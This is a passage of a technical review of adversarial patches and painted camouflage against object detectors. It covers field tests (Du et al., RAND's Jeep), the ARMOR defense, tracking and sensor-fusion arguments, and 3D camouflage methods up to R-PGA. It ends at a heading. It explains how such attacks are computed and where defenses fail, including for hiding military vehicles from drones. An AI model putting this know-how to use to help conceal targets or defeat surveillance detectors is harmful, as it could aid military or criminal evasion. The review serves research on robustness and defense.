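Bad weather also helps an attacker who uses no patch. In Woo and Lee's test, artificial weather alone cut the detector's mAP from 56 to 34. Du and colleagues printed only patches trained without artificial weather, so their field test doesn't show how a patch trained with it would perform in real rain.

### One set of field measurements, reported twice

Woo and Lee's June 2026 study takes its physical results from Du and colleagues' earlier field test, which its results table cites as the source. It could be mistaken for a second field test because it describes printed patches, three cars and two filming sites. All eleven ratios match the earlier ones to three decimal places, including the range of 0.197 to 0.343 for roof patches on the street, and the frame counts are the sums of the 2021 counts.

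An earlier Korean paper by the same two researchers, *Evaluating Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detectors in Satellite Aerial Imegery*, is clearer about this. It presents the work as a reproduction, with its own digital results and physical results taken from Du and colleagues. The two studies therefore share the same physical evidence, which comes from three cars filmed by one group. Such reuse is easy because the project's code page, which Kegard reproduces in *adversarial-yolov3-cowc*, links to the detector's weights, the photographs of both places and images from the physical test.

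The digital half replicates the original and mostly agrees with it. Roof patches lowered street scores by 73%, compared with 71% in 2021, and strips lowered them by 86%, compared with 81%. Woo and Lee also tried two strips, one on each side of the car, which lowered scores by 67%.

They also varied the weight of the smoothness term in the loss, which makes the strips easier to print. Some smoothing also strengthened the attack. The strips lowered scores by 33% without the term, by 81% with a weight of 1.0, and by 47% with a weight of 40, which produced almost plain strips. One likely reason smoothing helps is that the program shrinks the strips when it pastes them into a photograph, so fine speckle averages out to grey before the detector processes it.

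### The shortage of labelled images

The usual way to harden a detector is adversarial training, in which the defender repeatedly computes new attacks on the current network and trains it to give the right answer anyway. This tends to need a lot of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that in a simple mathematical model of data, robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the network or training method. They found a similar gap in experiments on standard image collections. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) calls this the sample complexity gap, meaning the extra examples a model needs to perform as well under attack as on ordinary inputs. The size of the gap depends on the kind of data, so the proof can't be used to estimate it for cars on a street.

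A defender at a particular site may have plenty of footage but only a few hundred labelled images, because someone has to draw the boxes by hand. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) suggests that unlabelled images can partly make up for this shortage. It splits the error under attack into two parts: how often the model is wrong on ordinary images, and how often its answer changes when someone disturbs the image. Measuring the second part takes no labels, because the defender only has to compare the model's answers before and after the disturbance. Zhai, Cai and colleagues used extra unlabelled images to improve robustness on two datasets of very small images. Detecting a car under a printed patch is a different task, so their result doesn't show that the same method would work there.

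New attacks make the shortage worse. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* studies defenders who receive only a few examples of each new attack and must retrain every time. A network retrained this way may fail to generalise from so few examples and may forget how to handle earlier attacks.

For their attack on the side street, Du and colleagues used the same 780 training images. They labelled the cars by running the detector and removing false boxes by hand, rather than drawing the boxes themselves. They then had to find the colours of 32,000 pixels for a roof patch, or 96,000 numbers, whereas the defender has to adjust a network with more than 60 million parameters.

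### Blacked-out backgrounds and random patches

In August 2026 researchers published ARMOR, a training method for defenders with few labelled images. They used Du and colleagues' photographs of the street, with the same 780 for training and 63 for testing. They also tried adversarial training, but it was unstable and gave bad results in every setting.

ARMOR simplifies an older method that has two computationally demanding steps. In that method, a large generative model first learns what realistic images look like, and the defender then trains the network on computed attacks that stay within that realistic range. ARMOR replaces the generative model with a black mask. The hand-drawn boxes already mark the cars, so a program can black out everything else without further labelling. ARMOR replaces the computed attacks with rectangles of random colours, which the program pastes onto the middle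 of every car. This trains the network to detect cars that have a sheet on the roof. The program also makes ten copies of every image and adds simulated weather at random.

The network then trains in three phases, first on whole images, next on images with the background blacked out, and finally on a mixture of the two. To find out which parts of the defense matter, the developers added them one at a time and measured the mean objectness score of the cars. In the table, the transferred patch was computed on the original, undefended detector, and each adaptive patch was computed on the version in its row.

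| Training | No patch | Transferred patch | Adaptive patch | AP with adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| With simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| With random patches as well | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| With the blacked-out phase as well | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| With the mixed phase as well (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

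The blacked-out phase produced the largest gain under adaptive attack, from 0.25 to 0.59. But it also reduced AP from 0.92 to 0.30, because the detector began to report cars where there were none. Training only on cars against black had given it no examples of roofs and road markings to reject. Part of the gain may therefore have come from a general increase in how often the detector labeled things as cars. The mixed phase raised AP to 0.97 while the cars kept their scores. When the developers skipped the blacked-out phase, the cars scored 0.49 under adaptive attack, so that phase does add some robustness beyond what the mixed phase provides.

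It is less obvious why removing the background should help against a patch on the roof. The developers argue that it makes the network rely only on features of the cars themselves. They support this with measurements of the network's representations, but the differences are small. One measure of how many independent directions the representations vary in fell from 1.74 to 1.64, with a spread of more than 0.5 in both cases. A simpler possibility is that some patches work by resembling empty road, and that a network trained partly without roads is less likely to treat that texture as evidence that no car is there.

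### How well the claim holds up

The main claim for ARMOR is that cars kept a mean score of 0.62 under adaptive attack, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the undefended detector and the other defenses. Those defenses were ordinary fine-tuning with simulated weather, a method that adds noise to the image and smooths the detector's output, image compression, and software that finds and erases patches.

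Of these defenses, only fine-tuning faced an attack designed against it. Each of the others adds a step, such as smoothing, compression or erasing, to the fine-tuned detector, and the developers reused the patch they had computed on that detector alone. An attacker who accounted for the added step could expect to do at least as well, so these defenses would probably score no higher under adaptive attack than they did in the reported tests. Reusing the patch does not inflate ARMOR's lead, but the reported scores can't show which of the other defenses is best.

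The choice of measure matters more. Under adaptive attack, the fine-tuned detector gave cars a mean score of only 0.14, yet its AP was 0.95, almost the same as ARMOR's 0.97, because nearly everything else in the images scored even lower. A defender on this street could have recovered most of the patched cars by lowering the threshold, with few false alarms. ARMOR's large advantage at the usual threshold of 0.5 becomes small when the defender is free to choose another. The confidence scores alone therefore make fine-tuning look like a more complete failure than it was. However, a lower threshold might produce more false alarms in a more cluttered place, and the defender would have to choose it before knowing what the attack looks like.

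The developers also tried to strengthen their own attack, and changed one detail at a time:

| Change to the adaptive attack | Mean score of cars with ARMOR |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| A different optimisation algorithm | 0.66 |
| Whole images instead of the mixture | 0.57 |
| Lowering the final probability instead of the raw score | 0.57 |
| Lowering the mean score instead of the highest | 0.52 |
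| Starting from random colours instead of the transferred patch | 0.48 |

The last change takes the average score just below the usual threshold, so the detector would miss many of the cars. The original attack had started from the patch for the undefended detector, which made it weaker. The developers take this as a sign that ARMOR has different weaknesses from the undefended detector. The result also shows how much a robustness figure can depend on a small decision by whoever runs the attack. Four of the five changes made the attack stronger, and combining several of them might lower the score further. ARMOR is an empirical defense, so unlike certified methods such as ObjectSeeker, it has no proof limiting how far the score could fall.

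Even 0.48 is well above the 0.14 to 0.30 that the other defenses scored against the original adaptive attack, though it only equals their best score against the transferred patch. Scores also varied widely from car to car. When the mean was 0.62, the standard deviation was 0.20, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars would already have been below 0.5.

### The printed test

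In the test with printed patches on car roofs, the developers report mean scores of 0.01 for the undefended detector, 0.38 for the fine-tuned one and 0.75 for ARMOR. The last two scores are close to the 0.36 and 0.73 reported for the transferred patch in edited images, so ARMOR seems to resist that patch about as well when it is printed as when it is digital.

This was a transfer attack, in which the attacker knew the undefended detector and had the training images but didn't account for ARMOR when computing the patch. The developers consider this the more realistic case, and for many attackers it may be. But in edited images, ARMOR's score fell from 0.73 to 0.62 when the attack used knowledge of the defense, and a better attack lowered it to 0.48. The printed result of 0.75 corresponds to the 0.73. The developers did not print a patch computed against ARMOR, so there are no physical results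 corresponding to the 0.62 and 0.48.

The developers also don't say whether they filmed the test themselves or used the public images, though they describe sticking a printed patch to the roof of a car, as Du and colleagues had done. The undefended detector's score of 0.01 is surprisingly low, since cars with roof patches on this street kept at least a fifth of their score in the 2021 footage. Different prints, a different selection of frames or a different way of counting missed cars could explain the difference.

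### Other places, layouts and cameras

The detector had an advantage in the street tests because it had already trained on images of the same street from the same position. All 843 photographs come from one video feed, and the 63 test images are the last in the sequence. A detector on a fixed camera could have the same advantage in use, but one on a drone over unfamiliar ground would not.

The developers repeated the digital test on drone images of a car park, again after training on images of the site. Under adaptive attack, ARMOR scored 0.71 on cars and fine-tuning scored 0.43. Fine-tuning had scored only 0.14 on the street, so the comparison between defenses depends heavily on the place. On a much smaller detector, YOLOv11n, a patch computed on YOLOv3 left ARMOR's score unchanged at 0.68 and lowered the fine-tuned version's score from 0.66 to 0.55. The developers tested the small detector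 only with this transferred patch.

The developers also tested the strips around the car. With strips computed on the undefended detector, cars scored 0.78 with ARMOR and between 0.21 and 0.66 with the other defenses. This is the layout where ARMOR would be expected to do well, because a network trained without backgrounds should be good at ignoring patterns on the ground. The developers did not compute strips against ARMOR itself, because that would have taken more than 600 times as much computation as a roof patch.

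ARMOR did worst with images unlike those in its training set. To test motion blur safely, the developers filmed palm-sized model cars with pull-back motors, using detectors trained on images of the street. Without a patch, the fine-tuned detector gave these cars a mean score of 0.95, while ARMOR gave them 0.65. With a printed transfer patch, the fine-tuned detector's score fell to 0.23 and ARMOR's to 0.59. The developers suspect that ARMOR relies so heavily on the car's appearance that it suffers more when blur changes it. A defender whose cameras often record moving vehicles would therefore detect unpatched cars less reliably with ARMOR than with fine-tuning.

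## A Jeep filmed from a drone: the RAND field test

On the side street, printed patches lowered a detector's scores from 40 metres up. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, tried something similar in the California desert. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They find such attacks hard to carry out and think that simpler methods often work better. RAND published the report in December 2022, but the team finished the research in August 2021, so the detectors are old by current standards.

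In the team's scenario, the US military searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio signals. Software goes through the data first, and people check whatever it flags. Zhang and colleagues leave out attacks that edit data inside the military's network, because anyone with that access could do more damage in other ways. They also leave out decoys. The enemy therefore has to hide the asset by changing the scene itself.

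### Three detectors and a four-foot sheet

For the camera test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property with cabins, trees and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres). *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a technical paper by five members of the team, describes 22 video sequences, most of them filmed at 400 feet, with strong glare and clouds of dust behind the Jeep. The team fixed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The main patches were paper sheets four feet (1.2 metres) square.

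The attacker had full knowledge of three Faster R-CNN detectors. The team had trained one on satellite images, one on cars photographed from aircraft, and one on drone images of a Humvee in the desert. Before printing any patches, the team pasted them into images from the same three collections. The table shows the results for the larger of two patch sizes. AP is lower here than in most of the studies above, partly because the team's average also includes much stricter requirements for how closely a predicted box must fit the object.

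| Detector trained on | AP, no patch | AP, random colours | AP, computed patch | Recall, no patch | Recall, computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Aircraft images of cars | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Drone images of a Humvee | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as detection rates falling to nearly zero. That is misleading for the Humvee detector, whose recall hardly changed. It still drew a box around the Humvee in most images, but it gave higher scores to many false boxes. The satellite detector was so weak to begin with that its result means little.

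The false boxes appear because the RAND team used an attack that raises the detector's total error, and filling the patch with false detections is an easy way to do that. The TNO group's program instead lowered objectness scores. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that such a patch makes little sense on a vehicle one wants to hide, since it would replace one box with several. They put it on the Jeep anyway so they could film it against many backgrounds. The test is therefore better evidence about whether a printed pattern can disturb a detector from the air than about patches designed for hiding.

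The printed patches did very little. According to Zhang and colleagues, at about 100 feet (30 metres) they made two of the detectors identify the Jeep as two objects, and the patches stopped working above that height. Hartnett and colleagues report that they could not find a single frame from the same test in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts are compatible if detecting the Jeep as two objects doesn't count as success, which it wouldn't for someone trying to hide it.

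Neither publication reports frame counts, so the 100-foot limit is based on examples. A count would have supported a firmer claim even if every attempt had failed. For example, Shrestha and colleagues photographed model vehicles with and without their printed decals, and the attack failed in all 21 pairs within the range of heights they had simulated. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of 21 failures would be (1 − *p*)²¹, which drops to 5% at about *p* = 0.13. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate under those conditions was below about 13%.

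The RAND team checked for simple mistakes. When they photographed the printed patches up close with a phone, the detector reported many objects that weren't there. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the failure arose somewhere between the printed sheet and the distant camera.

### Pixels per metre

The most likely cause is scale. For a camera pointing straight down, one metre of ground spans *f*/*h* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *h* is the height in metres, so doubling the height halves the number of pixels.

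RAND doesn't specify the lens, but a reasonable stand-in is the drone camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, which has a horizontal field of view of 84 degrees. At a height of *h* metres, it covers a strip of ground 1.8*h* metres wide, or 55 metres from 100 feet. The RAND video was 1,920 pixels wide, so each metre of ground would span 35 pixels. The last column of the table shows how many pixels of a 160-pixel pattern, counted along one side, fall within a single pixel of the video.

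| Height | Pixels per metre | Length of a 4.5-metre vehicle | Width of the 1.2-metre patch | Patch pixels per video pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 feet | 70 | 315 pixels | 85 pixels | 2 |
| 100 feet | 35 | 157 pixels | 43 pixels | 4 |
| 200 feet | 17 | 79 pixels | 21 pixels | 8 |
| 400 feet | 9 | 39 pixels | 11 pixels | 15 |

At 400 feet each pixel of the video averages a block of 15 by 15 patch pixels, so most of the pattern is lost. The vehicle is still 39 pixels long, which is long enough for many detectors to find. A finely detailed patch therefore stops working long before the vehicle becomes too small to detect. Shrestha and colleagues found a similar decline in simulation, using a two-metre decal against a model that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. In views from almost straight above, the attack succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres and 4% from 50 to 63 metres.

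But patches can work from more than 100 feet away. Du and colleagues used roof patches about as wide as RAND's sheets, and these lowered scores from 40 and 60 metres, or about 130 and 200 feet. They had computed the patches on images from the same two sites, at the size the patches would appear in the camera's images.

RAND printed its patches at the wrong size. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a pattern 160 pixels wide represents an object 48 metres wide, but the team printed it 1.2 metres wide, a fortieth of that. In a digital check, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size cancelled the attack. Most of the patches were trained without the random changes of size and angle that the TNO group used. The one patch trained with random scaling did no better, but a single patch is weak evidence that scaling doesn't help.

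Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work against real surveillance aircraft. That is about right for their own larger satellite patch, which measures 96 metres (320 pixels at 30 centimetres each). But that size comes from how they designed the patch. The TNO group's digital patches were only a fifth or a tenth as wide as the aircraft's bounding box.

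The detail a camera records also depends on its lens, not just its distance from the target. In the RAND scenario, an aircraft flies at 25,000 feet, 250 kilometres from its target. To detect a Jeep from there, the camera needs a lens long enough to give the Jeep a few dozen pixels, and a patch on the Jeep would take up a proportional share of them. The angle is a more serious problem for the attacker. The camera points less than two degrees below the horizontal, so a flat sheet on a roof would appear only about 3% as deep as it would from directly overhead.

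### What the attacker has to know

The RAND team also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a simple network to sort small images into ten classes, which it did with 73% accuracy. They then attacked it by computing a small shift for every pixel. An attacker without the network's weights had to train a stand-in network and use it for a transfer attack.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
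|---|---|
| The network itself (white-box) | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Guessing would give 10%, so even the attacker who knew nothing about the network made it almost useless. This fits poorly with the report's claim that attacks are difficult because they require a lot of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a note that revealing details of the model gave the attacker only a minor advantage in this experiment.

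The small gap may come from the image collection, CIFAR-10, which has about 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The team suspects that the pictures are so alike that the stand-in came out very similar to the real network. Blurring the attacker's training images to make them less similar raised the accuracy under attack only from 18% to 20%. Someone guessing at a military detector would probably have training images that differ far more from the defender's. The attack also changed every pixel of the image file, which nobody can do with a printed sheet. The experiments by Lian and colleagues with ten aerial detectors are a better guide. Their transferred patches ranged in effect from making the detector fail almost totally to doing little more than noise.

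Two defenses in the same experiment had serious drawbacks. The defender could keep spare networks and swap one in after a leak, but splitting the training data among them leaves each with less. With the data split three ways, accuracy under the black-box attack was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for the single network. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way made the attacks much weaker but lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

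### One detection in a hundred frames

Zhang and colleagues also believe that clever software could accurately track a moving vehicle even if a patch hid it in 99% of video frames. At 30 frames per second, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. This argument doesn't depend on the height of the camera.

They state that this figure assumes errors in different frames are uncorrelated. If the frames are independent, the chance of at least one detection in *n* frames is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 3.3 seconds and 95% after ten.

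However, tracking software commonly needs more than one detection to start a track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual rules for self-driving cars. At 30 frames per second, the software starts a track after detecting an object in six frames in a row, which filters out brief false alarms, and deletes the track after 60 frames without a detection. If detections come independently in 1% of frames, a run of six would take about a thousand years on average. RAND's argument therefore depends on software that can link isolated detections several seconds apart. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 33 metres in the average gap of 3.3 seconds, and rules loose enough to link detections that far apart would also turn more false alarms into tracks.

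The rule for deleting tracks helps the defender if the software is already following the vehicle when the attack begins. The attacker then has to hide the vehicle for two seconds without a break, which Jia and colleagues estimate requires a success rate of at least 98% per frame. If frames are independent, a patch that works in 99% of them would take about three seconds on average to do this, and one that works in 90% would take about three minutes.

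In practice, neighbouring frames are not independent. The drone and the vehicle hardly move in a thirtieth of a second, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. The detections then come in bursts. If the detector still finds the vehicle in 1% of frames overall, the average wait depends on the length of a burst:

| Average length of a burst | Average time from one burst to the next |
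|---|---|
| 1 frame | 3.3 seconds |
| 1 second | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 17 minutes |

When errors are correlated from frame to frame, the defender waits longer for a detection, but detections then tend to come in bursts, and one second of steady detections is enough to start a track. In an extreme case, a patch might hide the vehicle throughout 99 flights and fail throughout the hundredth. Its success rate per frame would still be 99%, but no amount of video from those 99 flights would reveal the vehicle. A drone that circles its target changes the angle and the light, so it gets more independent looks than one that hovers. RAND didn't measure how strongly errors were correlated in its footage.

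Attackers can also exploit the tracking itself. Jia and colleagues computed patches that erased a car's box and created another slightly to one side. The tracking software calculated a false speed from the shift and moved the track away from the real car. In 20 clips of driving video, this attack nearly always worked after fooling three frames in a row, while attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time.

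### Reflectors against radar

Printed colours have no effect on radar, so the team looked for another way to hide vehicles from it. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into a detailed image, and works at night and through vegetation. The team chose corner reflectors, cheap three-sided metal objects that send a radar pulse back to its source and appear in the image as bright spots.

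In a simulated test, the team trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar images, and it reached a mean AP of 57%. Placing a one-foot reflector on the centre of each vehicle reduced that to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random left it at 57%, so they had to be on the vehicles to have an effect. The team then retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, and its mean AP recovered to 56%.

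The test included both an attack and a response, which most patch studies lack, but the attacker didn't get to adapt to the retrained detector. That detector had learned to cope with a reflector in the centre of the vehicle, and the team expects that larger or more numerous reflectors could hide a vehicle entirely. Mean AP also falls when the detector finds a vehicle but names the wrong type, so the drop to 32% overstates how many vehicles disappeared. Retraining also depends on noticing the attack, and RAND expects the time this takes to be far less predictable than the time needed to update the software.

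Zhang and colleagues still consider reflectors a poor choice for hiding. Bright spots usually mean man-made objects, and simple software can find them without AI. The defender could then send a camera to look.

### Combining three kinds of sensor

Using radar, cameras and radio signals together should make hiding harder, since a printed patch affects only the camera. The size of the benefit depends on how the system combines the sensors. Suppose each sensor independently misses a vehicle 10% of the time, and the system reports a vehicle when at least two of the three detect it. The system then misses 2.8% of vehicles. If a patch defeats the camera completely, both other sensors have to detect the vehicle, and the system misses 19%. If the driver also keeps the radio off, only the radar can detect the vehicle, so the system never reports it.

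A system that accepts a detection from any one sensor would still find 90% of those vehicles by radar, but it would also report the false alarms from all three sensors. RAND didn't build or test a combined system, so its claim that sensor fusion would weaken these attacks is based on this kind of reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues warn against simple voting, citing a fatal accident. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a camera, radar and laser sensors struck a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path. The RAND team concludes that several sensors can fail on the same unusual case, and that a system should keep a record of where an object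 has been even when it cannot classify the object reliably.

### Whether a net would do better

RAND argues more broadly that an enemy has easier ways to hide. It draws on *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), in which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues urged researchers to start from what a real attacker wants and can do. In their best-known example, an attacker wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign. The attacker could compute a subtle sticker pattern, but this takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual model. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light.

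Gilmer and colleagues mostly criticized defenses against tiny changes to image files. They couldn't find a convincing real case in which an attacker needed the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original. That criticism doesn't apply to patches, which are plainly visible, but the question of whether the attacker has easier options still does. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) extends this question to hacking, and considers ordinary cyberattacks often more practical than adversarial examples for an attacker with access to the computers.

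A parked Jeep can also be hidden under a net or tarpaulin, or in a garage. Hartnett and colleagues write that a patch is a serious threat only if it works about as well as such methods, but they didn't test any of them, so RAND's conclusion about cameras is plausible but untested. The team directly compared a computed attack with simpler methods only in an experiment with voice recordings, in which software identified the speaker 82% of the time. That rate fell to 70% under the computed attack, 56% with added static and 32% with a slightly reduced sampling rate. The simple methods worked better, but the team had computed its attack to fool transcription software, not the speaker-identification software used in the comparison.

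A vehicle can't easily drive while covered by a net, and the TNO group pointed out that large aircraft are hard to cover quickly. A patch or paint scheme could be useful in those cases even if a net worked better on a parked car.

The main objection to RAND's conclusion is that its scenario involves distant aircraft, several sensors and people who check the results. Many drones now fly low and make decisions on board, including some in Ukraine. Such a drone may have only one camera and a small network, and there may be no time for anyone to check its detections. Hartnett and colleagues call small networks for low-power hardware an interesting class, but they didn't test them. The video argument is also weaker here. A drone that dives from 100 feet at 20 metres per second arrives in 1.5 seconds, or about 45 frames. If a patch works in 99% of frames, the detector would find the vehicle at least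 once in only 36% of dives, even if the frames were independent.

But a drone that comes down from 400 feet first passes through heights at which RAND's patches had no effect. It could detect the vehicle there and start tracking it before the pattern became clear enough to work. To stay hidden, the vehicle would need a pattern that works over the whole approach, but RAND's patches were very sensitive to changes in scale.

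## Painted vehicles: computed patterns, striped trucks and tires on bombers

The RAND team put flat sheets on its Jeep, but a descending drone's camera records a vehicle from many heights and angles. Paint can cover every side, so a painted pattern could in principle work throughout the approach. Researchers have computed such patterns against particular detectors since 2018. In late May 2026, photographs of Russian trucks with bold black and white stripes began circulating on social media. No public account suggests that anyone computed those stripes against a model.

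A computed pattern comes from a search for colours that one model handles badly. Stripes chosen by eye only make a truck look unlike those in the model's training images, and the painter cannot know in advance whether, or by how much, they will lower the detector's score.

### Wrapping a pattern around a vehicle

Wang and colleagues point out that a patch works only from some directions, and that the programs that compute patches treat the surface underneath as flat. To compute a pattern for a whole vehicle, researchers use a 3D model instead. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes the usual setup. The vehicle consists of a mesh *M*, which is a surface made of small flat facets, and a texture *T*, which is a flat image that wraps around the mesh. A renderer *R* draws the vehicle as it would look from a camera position *φ*. The program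 looks for the texture with the lowest average loss over many camera positions:

*T*\* = arg min E[ *L*( *f*( *R*(*M*, *T*, *φ*) ) ) ]

Here *f* is the detector and E is the average over *φ*. The TNO group used the same expectation over transformation for aircraft patches, but with a pasting step instead of a renderer.

To improve the texture, the program has to know how a small change of colour at one point *Tₖ* would alter the detector's score *S*. It works this out through every pixel *xⱼ* of the rendered picture:

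∂*S*/∂*Tₖ* = Σ (∂*S*/∂*xⱼ*) · (∂*xⱼ*/∂*Tₖ*), with the sum taken over all pixels *j*

The detector's weights determine how the score responds to each pixel. The renderer has to compute how each pixel responds to the texture, and a renderer that can do this is called differentiable. Ordinary simulators are not differentiable, and much of the early research developed ways around that problem.

### From CAMOU to RAUCA

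CAMOU, published in 2018, was the first physical camouflage for vehicles computed against a detector, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025). Its developers trained an extra neural network to imitate the simulator and the detector together, so that it predicted the score a painted vehicle would get. They alternated between training this network and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted score, so the quality of the search was limited by the accuracy of the predictions. *CCA* (2020) instead used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many patterns in the simulator itself and creates new ones from the best, so it needed no predictions. That study tested its patterns only in simulation.

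FCA (2022) used a differentiable renderer to compute a pattern covering the entire vehicle. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents full coverage as a remedy for patterns that failed from some viewpoints. ACTIVE (2023) projected its pattern onto the vehicle along three axes, so that the same pattern could fit vehicles of different shapes. *RAUCA* (2024) added weather and lighting to the renderer.

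Earlier programs computed a colour for each facet of the mesh and then converted the result into a flat texture, but the conversion weakened the attack. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), an extended version of RAUCA, computes the flat texture directly. It also replaces a fixed set of 128 camera positions with a wider range.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, whose method is called GCAC, identifies two problems with averaging over many views. First, a distant vehicle covers few pixels, so each distant view adjusts only scattered points of the texture. Second, a change of colour that lowers the score from one angle may raise it from another, so the adjustments partly cancel out.

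### Gaussian splatting and the hardest views

In 2025 and 2026, a group led from Sun Yat-sen University replaced the hand-built vehicle model with one reconstructed from photographs. The technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents an object as a very large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs. A blob centred at *μ* fades with distance according to

*g*(*x*) = exp( −½ (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*) )

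where the matrix Σ sets its size, stretch and direction. Each blob also has a colour and an opacity. Starting from a few photographs taken from different sides, a program adjusts all the blobs until the rendered pictures match the photographs. The rendering is fast, realistic and differentiable.

The group's first version, PGA (2025), used standard Gaussian splatting, in which a blob's colour depends on the direction from which the camera views it, because real surfaces reflect light differently in different directions. The attack could therefore give the car one pattern from the left and another from above, which paint cannot do. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stores the surface's own colour separately from the light that falls on it and lets the program change only the surface colour. It also varies the lighting on the car, and a second neural network redraws the background to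 match.

The other change concerns the angles from which camouflage fails. Lou and colleagues mapped where three earlier methods fail and found similar combinations of viewing direction and height, whatever the pattern. They attribute this to the car's shape and to parts the pattern doesn't cover, such as windows. An average over all angles can obscure these failures. If a pattern hides a vehicle from 95% of directions, a drone circling it still passes through the other 5% on every circuit.

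R-PGA therefore keeps a table with a difficulty score *sᵢ* for every combination of angle, distance and lighting. After each round, it moves the entry halfway towards the latest loss, and it picks the next views with probability

*P*(*i*) = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*)

If the loss is the detector's score for a single image, a view where the car still scores 0.9 comes up about 2.2 times as often as one where it scores 0.1.

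Lou and colleagues argue that this sampling is mathematically equivalent to lowering an upper limit on the worst-case loss. But the equivalence is exact only if the table holds current losses, and it holds running averages. The limit is also loose, since with a hundred entries it can exceed the true worst case by up to ln 100 (about 4.6), while a detector's score cannot exceed 1. The sampling may well make the pattern work more evenly, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it works from the worst angle.

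### R-PGA in simulation

Lou and colleagues tested their pattern in CARLA, a driving simulator. The camera circled the car in 20-degree steps, at ten heights from level to directly overhead, at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres and in six kinds of weather and light, giving 4,320 images for each pattern. They computed every pattern on YOLOv3 and tested it on six detectors, including YOLOv3, so the other five results are transfer attacks. The table gives AP for four of the detectors and the average for all six.

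| Pattern | YOLOv3 | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | PVT (transformer) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| FCA | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| ACTIVE | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| RAUCA | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| RAUCA, extended | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| PGA | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| R-PGA | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

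The averages here are calculated from the six results. The study's printed averages are slightly too low for most of the older patterns, which makes R-PGA's lead look smaller than it was.

Whole-vehicle patterns became stronger between 2022 and 2026, at least in this simulator. No single component explains R-PGA's lead. When Lou and colleagues removed either the separate surface colour, the redrawn background or the focus on hard views, the average AP rose to between 0.10 and 0.13, still lower than for any older pattern.

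The detectors were weak even on the unpainted car, where YOLOv3 reached an AP of only 0.53. All six were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with few cars seen from above, and many of the test views are steep. A detector trained on aerial images might be more robust.

The study has no control such as a car painted all over in random colours. The closest is FCA, which covers the car with a garish pattern. In this test it lowered YOLOv3's AP by only three points and Faster R-CNN's by 22. An odd-looking pattern is therefore not enough to defeat every detector, though it can make some less accurate.

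The same pattern was much less effective against two larger models, DINO and GLIP, which Lou and colleagues call foundation models because of their broad training. R-PGA lowered DINO's AP from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67. A detector with an AP of 0.74 still finds most of the cars, although Lou and colleagues describe the result as effectively compromising even the most advanced vision systems. As in the experiments by Lian and colleagues with ten aerial detectors, the pattern's effect depends heavily on the detector.

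### R-PGA on a toy car

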